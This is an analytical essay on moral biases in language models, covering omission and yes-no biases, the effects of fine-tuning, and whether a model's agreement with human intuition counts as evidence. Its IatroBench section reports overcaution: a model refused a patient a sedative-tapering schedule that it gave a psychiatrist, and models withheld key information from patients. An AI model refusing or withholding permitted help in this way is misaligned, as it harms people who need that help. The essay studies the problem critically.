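| Caution | Weak or absent | Large | Strongest where doing nothing looks safest to raters |
| Norms | Weak or absent | Large, and in line with the principles | Follows the distinction that the principles draw |

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can test whether the asymmetry comes from human text, but it cannot distinguish between caution and norms as causes. More than one hypothesis may be true. For example, fine-tuning might bring out an asymmetry that the base model has learned but rarely shows when asked a question.

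### Three versions of Llama

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared the base Llama 3.1 model with a version fine-tuned for general chatbot use and with Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

Including Centaur let the study test whether further training of any kind creates the biases. Centaur also went through further training, but its training data recorded participants' choices in experiments, not what makes a good reply from an assistant. The biases therefore seem to depend on the kind of training.

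Maximilian Maier, one of the paper's authors, told Dolan that the biases were caused by training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He also said that asking people how much they like a model's replies is not enough to detect such problems. The study supports his claim that chatbot training as a whole caused the biases, but it does not show that people's ratings of replies were responsible. Chatbot training also uses sample conversations, and sometimes written principles, and either could have had the same effect.

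A model could have picked up the omission bias from people's writing. But imitation is an unlikely source of a strong tendency to say "no", because people showed little yes-no bias in the Reddit dilemmas.

The study covers only one family of models, and base models are hard to test with questions. Because a base model only continues text, its "yes" or "no" may have little to do with the story. Suppose a quarter of its answers depend on the story and the rest split evenly between "yes" and "no". If 70% of the answers that depend on the story favour inaction, only 55% of all its answers will. A finding of no bias is therefore convincing only if the same base model also answers correctly when one option is plainly better. OMIT does not help here, because the main models that Lee and colleagues tested all seem to be assistant versions.

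### Judgements of intention

A similar contrast between base and fine-tuned models appears in three model families for the Knobe effect, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, even if the agent cared equally little about it in both cases. The effect is not strictly a moral asymmetry, because the outcomes differ in value, but judgements of intention strongly affect judgements of blame.

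Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave models 40 stories with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentionally Bill caused the deaths, from 0 to 10. The researchers collected 283 ratings of each story from each model, to match the number of people in an earlier study.

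| Model | Base: bad / good side effect | Difference | Fine-tuned: bad / good side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |

Fine-tuning increased the effect in every family. However, two of the three base models averaged close to 5 for both kinds of story, which is about what a program printing random numbers from 0 to 10 would average. These two models may have had no leaning, or they may hardly have responded to the stories at all.

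Raimondi and colleagues also altered the models' internal computations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the same story through the base and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned version's numbers at one layer with the base version's, and let the remaining layers produce the rating. Replacing the numbers at a single critical layer was enough to eliminate the effect.

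This is stronger evidence than a comparison of answers, because it shows that the effect depends on something fine-tuning changed at or before that layer. But the swap could also remove the effect by making the model less responsive to every story. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the altered model still distinguishes clearly intentional acts from accidents.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

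Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They attribute models' biases mainly to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuning data were public and whose fine-tuned versions had different biases.
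2. They fine-tuned each model on its own original data and, separately, on the data meant for the other, which gave four combinations.
3. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
4. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no systematic bias.
5. They checked whether models had more similar scores when they shared a base model or when they shared fine-tuning data.

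Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The base-model score was statistically significant but low, so even models with the same base differed a good deal. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two different sets of conversations.

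Some biases also varied with the seed, from near zero with one to much larger with another, although the data and the base model were the same. This is another reason for caution about Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, because the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 is the product of one particular course of training. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

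The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out, and they do not claim that base models already show the biases. They tested belief bias, in which a believable conclusion affects whether an argument seems valid. On one measure, OLMo went from 0.00 before its original fine-tuning to 0.53 afterwards, and T5 from 0.03 to 0.39. On another, OLMo fell from 0.04 to −0.32 while T5 rose from −0.03 to 0.50.

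An invented example shows how both findings could be true. Suppose two base models show no omission bias and have these scores after fine-tuning.

| | Fine-tuned on data set 1 | Fine-tuned on data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Base model B | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The choice of base model changes the score by 0.30 and the choice of fine-tuning data set by 0.05, so pretraining explains most of the variation between the four models. Yet none of them would have the bias without fine-tuning. Swapping the data sets can't show the effect of rewarding caution if both of them reward it.

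There are other reasons not to treat the study as evidence for the text hypothesis. None of the 32 biases was a moral asymmetry like those in trolley cases. They included loss aversion, stereotyping and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The closest to omission bias was status quo bias. The fine-tuning data consisted of instructions with sample answers, so the experiment did not test training on people's ratings, which Maier suspects is the source of the asymmetry. OLMo and T5 also differ in both design and training text, so a difference in their biases need not come from the text.

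### Predicting what people do

If human text gives base models human-like habits and later training changes those habits, base models should predict people's choices better than assistants do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants.

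The researchers gave each model a transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer the participant gave. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. If the participant said "no", a model that gave "no" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.51, and one that gave it 0.2 scores 1.61.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every comparison. Predictions worsened by an average of *d* = 0.11 in models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in models trained to reason. These effects are small, but in successive generations of Qwen, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept improving.

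The fine-tuned models also did worse when Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the participant's. This measure doesn't penalise a model for putting too much probability on one answer when people's answers vary, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

The loss also varied by topic. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average losses of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for experiments on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

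They cite Cheung and colleagues among earlier researchers who found that human-like biases tend to disappear with more training. This conflicts with the fourth study, in which the biases appeared with chatbot training. Both results are still compatible with the main finding, because a model can become less like people by losing a bias they have or by developing a stronger one than theirs.

The comparison provides little evidence about moral asymmetries in particular. Only two of the studies that Binz and colleagues added to an earlier collection are labeled "moral judgment": the Moral Machine experiment and Cheung and colleagues' study of omission and yes-no biases. The transcripts also include the participant's earlier answers, so a base model could predict a cautious participant well by continuing the pattern, even if it would show no caution when asked a single question.

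Fine-tuning can make models more human-like. On experiments outside its training data, the fine-tuned model Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by an average of *d* = 0.28.

### Whether training rewards caution

The evidence so far suggests that chatbot training strengthens some asymmetries, at least in the models tested. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) explains how this could happen by comparing language models to doctors who order unnecessary tests because the law punishes a missed test more than a wasteful one. If training penalizes harmful statements heavily, hardly penalizes harmful silence and mildly rewards refusal, a model will earn the most reward by refusing when it is uncertain.

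Suppose raters give a useful answer 2 points, a refusal 1 point and a harmful answer −10 points. If the probability of harm is *p*, answering scores an average of 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p* points. Answering is better than refusing only if *p* is below 1 in 12, or about 8%. If raters instead gave −3 points to a refusal that left someone in danger, answering would be better whenever *p* was below 5 in 12, or about 42%.

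Gringras tested models on 60 medical scenarios, some of which had two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, the patient has a ten-day supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five responses that Gringras graded. When a psychiatrist asked, it provided one in all five.

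Across 22 such pairs, five models left out more important information when the question came from a patient. The average gap was 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 when a separate model did the judging. The versions also differed in style and in some clinical details, so it is not certain that the gap came from who was asking.

The grading may be better evidence for the caution hypothesis. A detailed assessment scored 551 responses as harmful omissions, but the main judging model gave 477 of them a score of zero for omission. Gringras attributes this to the scoring rules rather than the judging model, because two physicians who used the same rules agreed with the judging model about as well as they agreed with each other. If developers train models with similar rules, the training could penalize harmful actions but miss most harmful omissions.

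His direct test did not support the hypothesis. Before collecting the data, he had predicted that the gap between patients and doctors would be larger in models with more safety training. The correlation was only 0.10, though five models are too few to rule out a relationship.

These results are also not direct evidence about omission bias in moral advice. A model that withholds a dosing schedule is itself omitting something, whereas a model that advises someone to leave an injured deer alone is answering fully and recommending that the person not act. Training that makes a model withhold information might also make it recommend inaction, but a model could refuse often and still recommend action whenever it answers.

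### Developers' written principles

Developers might also want their models to treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, for practical reasons. A ban on causing harm specifies what a model should avoid in each reply, while a general duty to prevent harm might require it to intervene based on stories it cannot check.

Developers do not seem to treat silence as automatically safe in their published principles. Gringras summarises Anthropic's position as saying that helpfulness takes priority over harmlessness when withholding help would cause harm, and says that OpenAI's documents contain similar statements. A model that followed this principle would give the patient more help. Gringras therefore sees his benchmark as measuring the gap between what developers write and how their models behave.

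This does not refute the norms hypothesis. A developer can count some refusals as harmful and still hold that causing harm is generally worse than allowing it. Principles about a model's own replies also do not determine what the model should recommend to people choosing between acting and not acting.

The pattern of answers is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. A principle about causing harm would not explain why the models in Cheung and colleagues' study favoured inaction even when acting broke no moral rule, or why a model would advise against both starting a promised repayment and cancelling one. Nor would any sensible principle justify a preference for the word "no". The change from a bias towards "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a bias towards "yes" in Claude Sonnet 5 looks more like a side effect of training than a moral view Anthropic wanted its models to have.

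The models' greater approval of the switch than of the push may have a different origin from their bias towards inaction. The hypothesis that an asymmetry comes from human text is most plausible for this one, because so many writers have published the usual verdicts on the two cases. But none of the comparisons between base and fine-tuned models described here tested the switch against the push, and a bias towards inaction in one set of dilemmas doesn't show where this difference comes from.

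### Experiments that would decide

The most useful experiment would be to give one model the same moral dilemmas at successive stages of training. Itzhak and colleagues recommend tracking biases during pretraining, and researchers could test the model again after training on sample conversations, after training on ratings and after any training on written principles. Olmo is a suitable model because its developers publish how they train it. The questions would need paired frames, both yes-no wordings and some easy cases to check that the base model is responding to the stories.

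An asymmetry that appears during pretraining and changes little afterwards would support the text hypothesis. A sudden rise after training on ratings would support the caution hypothesis. Several runs with different seeds would show whether the rise was more than chance.

Researchers could then look for the cause by auditing the ratings. They would take pairs of replies that are equally clear, polite and detailed, but where one recommends acting and the other recommends doing nothing, and count how often raters prefer the second. Even if raters favored inaction, the model might have learned its bias elsewhere, so researchers would also need to retrain it on a balanced set of ratings and see whether the bias shrinks.

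Researchers could test the norms hypothesis by training two copies of a model on principles that differ only in whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it or equally bad. If the hypothesis is right, the copies should differ on cases of doing and allowing harm, but not on whether to start or cancel a bank transfer.

To test the text hypothesis, researchers would need to change the pretraining data. They could train a small model on text without any discussion of trolley problems or of killing and letting die, and compare it with a model trained on text from which the same amount had been removed at random. If the filtered model still rated the switch as more acceptable than the push, it could not have learned this by repeating philosophers' verdicts. It might still have learned it from novels, news reports and court cases, in which people blame each other for what they do. Filtering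 out all of these would also remove much of what the model needs to understand the dilemmas.

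## What a model's agreement with human intuition shows

Most people approve of throwing the switch and condemn the push. If a language model does too, that agreement alone does not show that the human verdicts are correct. Nor does it rule out that emotion explains those verdicts, or that people are born with the principles behind them. It also does not show that every argument debunking people's verdicts debunks the model's too.

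### Whether agreement confirms the intuition

When two strangers describe the same car leaving a robbery, the second description supports the first if it was given independently, but adds no evidence if the second stranger is only repeating what he read in the first one's statement.

A model's verdict is a copy in this sense if the model would have given it whether or not the human intuition was correct. Repeating a philosopher's verdict on the footbridge case would count, and so would applying a pattern learned from people's writing to an unpublished story. New stories like those used by Fränken and colleagues therefore rule out recall but not copying.

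An invented example shows how much copying matters. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and the model copies people with probability *c* and otherwise judges for itself, correctly with probability *r*. If the intuition is correct, the model agrees whenever it copies or judges correctly, which has a probability of *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*. If the intuition is wrong, the model agrees whenever it copies or makes a mistake, which has a probability of *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the intuition is correct by

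[*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)].

The table gives the results for *r* = 0.8, starting from even odds.

| How often the model copies (*c*) | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Confidence in the intuition rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

If a model copies most of the time, better judgement hardly strengthens the evidence from its agreement. Even if a model that copies in a fraction *c* of cases were always right in the rest, its agreement could multiply the odds that an intuition is correct by at most 1 ÷ *c*, which is 1.11 when *c* is 0.9. The same limit applies to a unanimous verdict from several models if they all copy the same text in the same cases.

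Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. A model that only copies human answers never disagrees with them, so on these assumptions a model that rejects the intuition must have judged for itself. Its disagreement multiplies the odds against the intuition by 4, however rarely the model judges for itself. Real models also disagree with people because of the wording or order of the options, which weakens this evidence. If a model copies 90% of the time, judges for itself 5% of the time and answers at random the other 5%, disagreement multiplies the odds against the intuition by less than 2.

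Nobody knows the real values of *c* and *r*, and *r* is especially hard to estimate because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Most researchers have not tried to measure *r*. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen cases, which a model could do perfectly by copying those judgements.

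*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It uses dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the considerations that a good analysis should mention. When earlier researchers scored models' essays against these rubrics, even the best models did fairly poorly. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics instead. Those from three leading models included between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. The models also listed many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

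This is good evidence that models know which considerations people think matter, but weaker evidence about *r*, the chance of reaching a correct verdict independently. A model with only three billion parameters captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content, almost as much as one of the leading models, though the small model's essays scored far lower. The test therefore seems to measure knowledge of moral considerations more than skill in weighing them, a distinction Zhu and Lazar also make. A model could have learned the considerations from philosophers' writing, including those missing from a particular rubric.

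*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* defends research that treats a model's response to a thought experiment as evidence in its own right rather than as a prediction of what people would say. The motivation is that irrelevant factors and misunderstandings distort people's responses, and future models might avoid both. In a test about free will, current models understood the scenarios better than human participants did, but framing and question order still strongly affected their responses. The paper concludes that models are not yet reliable sources of intuitions.

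A model that understood every story and ignored all irrelevant wording might still have learned from people that pushing is wrong. In that case, its agreement with them would not be independent evidence that pushing is wrong.

Differences between the models would be a better source of independence. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a proposal by Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuitions about cases. They would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask those systems philosophical questions. If very different approaches led to similar answers, this would be some evidence that they were tracking the truth.

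But systems can reason differently and still start from the same human intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that models trained on human data will probably pick up many of these intuitions, and that careful reasoning might only make mistaken beliefs consistent with each other. Success at forecasting would not show which starting points in ethics are correct. The systems' agreement would be more impressive if they had learned from different material, or if they agreed on a verdict that most people reject.

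People copy each other too. *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (Jones 2025) argues for taking seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs comes from what others tell us. If most people learned from their parents that killing is worse than letting die, the agreement of a million people is weaker evidence than a million independent judgments would be. This makes the comparison between people and models fairer, but only by lowering the value of human agreement as evidence, and the model's agreement still adds no new evidence.

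Even an independent adviser might offer only limited support. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that another person's moral opinion is never enough basis for forming a moral judgement, but can sometimes be a reason to revise one. On this view, you may learn from a careful friend's disagreement that you have probably made a mistake, without learning what makes the act right or wrong. If the same holds for models, a surprising disagreement with one could be a good reason to reconsider the footbridge case, but the model's verdict could not replace an argument about the man's rights or the five lives.

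### Whether it refutes the emotional explanation

A language model has never pushed anyone and has no body that could recoil from the idea. If its answers still call the push wrong, that might seem to show that emotion plays no part in the human verdict.

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, tested well-known models on moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem. A revised version of the study covered eight models, of which seven chose to pull the lever. Six refused to push the man, one declined to answer, and Google's Gemini chose to push. The researchers think the models learned this pattern from human culture, since the models have no bodily aversion to pushing. They admit that the dilemmas are very well known and that training after the base model stage may have contributed.

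Their explanation is plausible for models but does not carry over to people. Someone who has been blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue. Sighted people give the same answer, but they learn it by seeing the colors. Similarly, people might condemn the push because of an aversion and then write about it, and a model might learn the verdict from what they wrote. The emotional explanation of the human pattern therefore predicts that models will show the same pattern, so finding it in models is no evidence against that explanation.

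The models do disprove the stronger claim that nothing without emotions could produce the pattern. They also raise the possibility that people could have learned it from language too. But the experiments on people suggest that language is not the only source. The patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had presumably heard and read much the same things about morality as everyone else, yet they approved of harming one person to save others much more often. If verdicts learned from language were enough to produce the usual answers, a weakened emotional response should have made little difference.

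A model's reaction to emotional text does not help a debunker argue that condemnation of the push comes from an emotional reaction either. Unpleasant passages make some small models judge more harshly, which resembles the effect of a bad mood. But a model without moods could do the same if it learned from text that people in a bad mood judge others harshly, so the debunker still needs evidence about people.

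### Whether it refutes an innate moral grammar

Some researchers think people are born with moral principles, much as one influential theory holds that they are born with principles of grammar. In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin describes this as the view that all human beings have an innate mental faculty specifically for morality, which gives them a universal moral grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail is one of the view's best-known defenders, but Martin thinks it is deeply flawed.

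The analogy starts from the fact that speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule. Similarly, most participants in the study by Hauser and colleagues could not explain why they judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. The argument for innateness then has three steps:

1. Children come to follow a principle that distinguishes the two kinds of harm.
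2. The examples and corrections they receive are too few and too varied to teach them that principle.
3. So the principle, or something that strongly guides children towards it, must be innate.

Language models might seem to refute the second step. In new stories, GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated harm used as a means less permissible than harm caused as a side effect, though developers do not build a doctrine of double effect into them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect moral categories in a model's internal computations. The paper says this suggests that large-scale statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision, though these abstractions can be brittle and biased.

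However, the second step is about what children can learn from the evidence they have, and a model has far more. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 73 million in ten years. A model trained on one trillion words gets nearly 14,000 times as many, and developers often use several trillion. Some of the text also states the doctrine of double effect and illustrates it with trolley cases, which few parents do. A model's success therefore shows that a system without an innate moral grammar can learn the pattern from a very large amount of text, but it doesn't show that a child could learn it from the evidence children have.

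Linguists have had the same debate about syntax. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), defenders of innate grammar argue that the language children hear is too limited in amount and kind to teach them the correct rules. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers tested this by training models on a small collection of text that included children's books and speech addressed to children. The winning models did better on a standard test of syntax than models trained on trillions of words. It is still an open question whether such models can learn grammar as efficiently as children from the same kind of input.

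Applying this debate to morality is an extrapolation, but it suggests a useful experiment. Researchers could train a model on about as much text as a child might hear, with no philosophy or trolley problems, and then test it on new stories about means and side effects. If it distinguished them as people do, the argument for innateness would be much weaker. A failure would strengthen that argument only slightly, because the model would lack other experiences that children learn from, such as seeing people get hurt, watching how others react and finding out what their own actions cause.

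A model's success would show only that people could learn the principle, not that they do. Experiments on human learners test this more directly. Ayars and Nichols, for example, changed what participants expected of a new rule by first teaching them other rules. Neither kind of result would help a debunker much, because a principle might track moral truth or fail to whether it is innate or learned.

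### Whether debunking people's verdicts debunks the model's

If a model copies people's verdicts, whatever undermines those verdicts also undermines the model's. Suppose that muscular force is morally irrelevant, and that people condemn the push only because it involves such force. A model that learned this verdict from them has no better basis for it, even though the model never reacted to the force itself.

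If people's verdicts are well supported, the value of the model's copies depends on how often they match those verdicts. Suppose people are right about a type of case with probability *h*, and the model gives the same verdict with probability *f*, whether or not they are right. The model is then right with probability *hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*). If people are right 90% of the time and the model matches them 90% of the time, the model is right 82% of the time. If people do no better than chance, neither does the model, however often it matches them.

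A model that learned its moral judgments from people can sometimes judge better than a typical person. People's answers vary with details such as the order in which they read two cases. A model that learned from millions of people might come close to their average, in which some of these errors cancel out. But averaging does not remove an error that most people share, so if nearly everyone reacts to muscular force, the average verdict will reflect that reaction. Models also add errors of their own, such as a tendency to answer "no".

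### How faithful the copies are

A model can closely match people's answers on a standard set of questions and still not have learned what people respond to. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios were too similar to text in the model's training data. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to give each a different meaning. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him".

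The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave four models the same instructions, along with some sample ratings, and asked for each rating ten times.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
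|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of cutting off a beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when the purpose was a shave, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and mildly disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns at about 3.8. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, did about as well as Llama.

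On the original scenarios alone, all four models would have seemed to match human judgments almost perfectly. The reworded scenarios reveal a different fault from those found in trolley experiments. GPT-4o-mini barely changed its ratings when the meaning of the story changed completely, whereas it had changed its verdict on the push when Himmelreich altered the form of the question, which should have made little or no difference.

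Some of the reworded scenarios are strange, however. In one, a man stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and in another, a helpful neighbour offers to paint an old man's dog. People's ratings of these stories varied widely and often averaged near zero, so confusion about what the stories meant may explain part of the drop in correlation. The difference between people and models was clearer for the two GPT models. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher for Llama or Centaur than for people, although a separate analysis found that rewording affected these models and people differently. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

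More capable models can be less like humans in their moral judgements. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave many models a survey based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different concerns from a nationally representative human sample, and the differences were larger for more capable models.

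Models can also match people's verdicts while giving different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. Three people from a group of five judged each item, and so did seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. For three of the five types of question, the people and the models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

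The three leading models gave the same verdict as the majority of people on between 88.3% and 88.9% of the items, but often for different reasons. In one item, a driver says he need not pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about excuses, people's most common classification was "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57.0%). When people named a moral principle in these cases, they most often chose keeping promises, which the models chose much less often.

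Machidon and colleagues also measured how often two judges gave the same reasons for the same item. Where judges could choose several principles, the score is the number that both chose divided by the number that either chose. If one judge chooses harm and honesty and the other chooses harm and respect, they share one of three principles and score 0.33. For the other questions, the score is how often the two judges chose the same reason.

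| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in cases about excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reasons in cases about justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

People share fewer reasons with models than with each other, but the gap is only 3 to 10 percentage points. Much of the difference between a person and a model on any one item would therefore also appear between two people. The models' consistent preference for some reasons over others, such as "morally wrong" over "irrelevant", is better evidence that they are imperfect copies of people. The leading models also agree with each other much more than people do, as one would expect if they learned from similar text and were trained in similar ways.

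The study had few participants, and they shared a broadly Central European background. The researchers also warn that the reasons a model states may not have caused its verdict. None of the ten principles on the list concerns using someone as a means or the difference between killing and letting die, so the study does not show which reasons models give for the asymmetries in trolley cases.

People who reach the same verdict for different reasons can disagree about new cases. Suppose one person condemns pushing the man off the footbridge because it uses him as a means, and another condemns it because it is violent. If a trap door replaces the push, the first person still has a reason to object and the second does not. A model that matched people on the push alone could be like either of them. There is some evidence that older models learned verdicts without the principles that usually go with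 them. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, in which the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of particular cases, compared with between 17% and 38% for people.

### Whether developers should remove the asymmetries

Researchers who find a human-like bias in a model usually treat it as a fault to correct. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question this in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They accept the consensus that developers should reduce social stereotypes in models, but they think nobody has properly discussed whether developers should also reduce cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from some standard of good reasoning.

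They object to two assumptions. The first is that people would reason better without such biases. A mental shortcut can be a sensible adaptation to particular circumstances, as when a doctor describes a treatment by its survival rate to give a frightened patient hope. The second is that a model without biases would be neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would hit the three, which is not neutral. Removing the bias would not be neutral either, because someone must first decide what the car ought to do.

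This argument is convincing for the difference between killing and letting die. A developer who trains a model to treat the two alike takes the consequentialist side in a dispute that philosophers have not settled. As with the parole judges, requiring consistency does not determine which verdict to change.

However, leaving the asymmetry in place is also a choice. The model will give advice either way, and a developer who knows about the asymmetry and releases the model is partly responsible for that advice. It would be circular to reply that the developer only allows the bias, because the question at issue is whether the difference between allowing and causing matters. The asymmetry may also be an unintended product of chatbot training that no one chose.

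Those who favour removing biases can also argue that a popular language model that always advises doing nothing affects millions of people, whereas a friend with the same habit affects only a few. Dentella and colleagues themselves note that people tend to trust automated tools too much and often accept a model's confident answers even when they are wrong. In the dilemmas used by Cheung and colleagues, the models favoured inaction more than people did, so a developer who only wanted to reflect ordinary moral opinion would still have a reason to reduce the bias.

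Dentella and colleagues describe two policies. Developers could remove all such biases, treating consistent reasoning as the standard, or they could keep the ones that work well in practice. The second policy requires deciding what counts as working well, which may vary between groups and situations. For a moral asymmetry, that decision reopens the original dispute. A consequentialist will say that a bias towards inaction works badly if more people die, and a deontologist will reply that the number of deaths is not the only test.

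They also apply their criticism to the yes-no bias, where it is much less convincing because a developer can correct that bias without deciding which option is better. A model's preference for "no" helps nobody, unlike the doctor's choice of words, which is meant to comfort a patient.

Developers could therefore ask whether any serious moral view would defend a difference between two answers. None would defend a difference that comes only from the word "no" or the order of the options, so removing it doesn't favor any of these views. Hardly any would defend advising a debtor both not to start a promised repayment and not to cancel one already scheduled. But many would defend treating killing as worse than letting die, so a developer would need a moral argument to remove that difference.

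Where the dispute is real, a model could explain it to the user. If a user asks whether to switch off a patient's ventilator to save five others, the model could explain that some people think this would kill the patient, that others think it would only let him die, and that which view is right may affect whether switching it off is permissible. The user would then be less likely to mistake a contested verdict for a neutral one. But explaining the dispute takes longer, and a user who needs a decision may still ask the model to choose. The developer then has to decide, at least for that answer, how much the difference between doing harm and allowing it should count.
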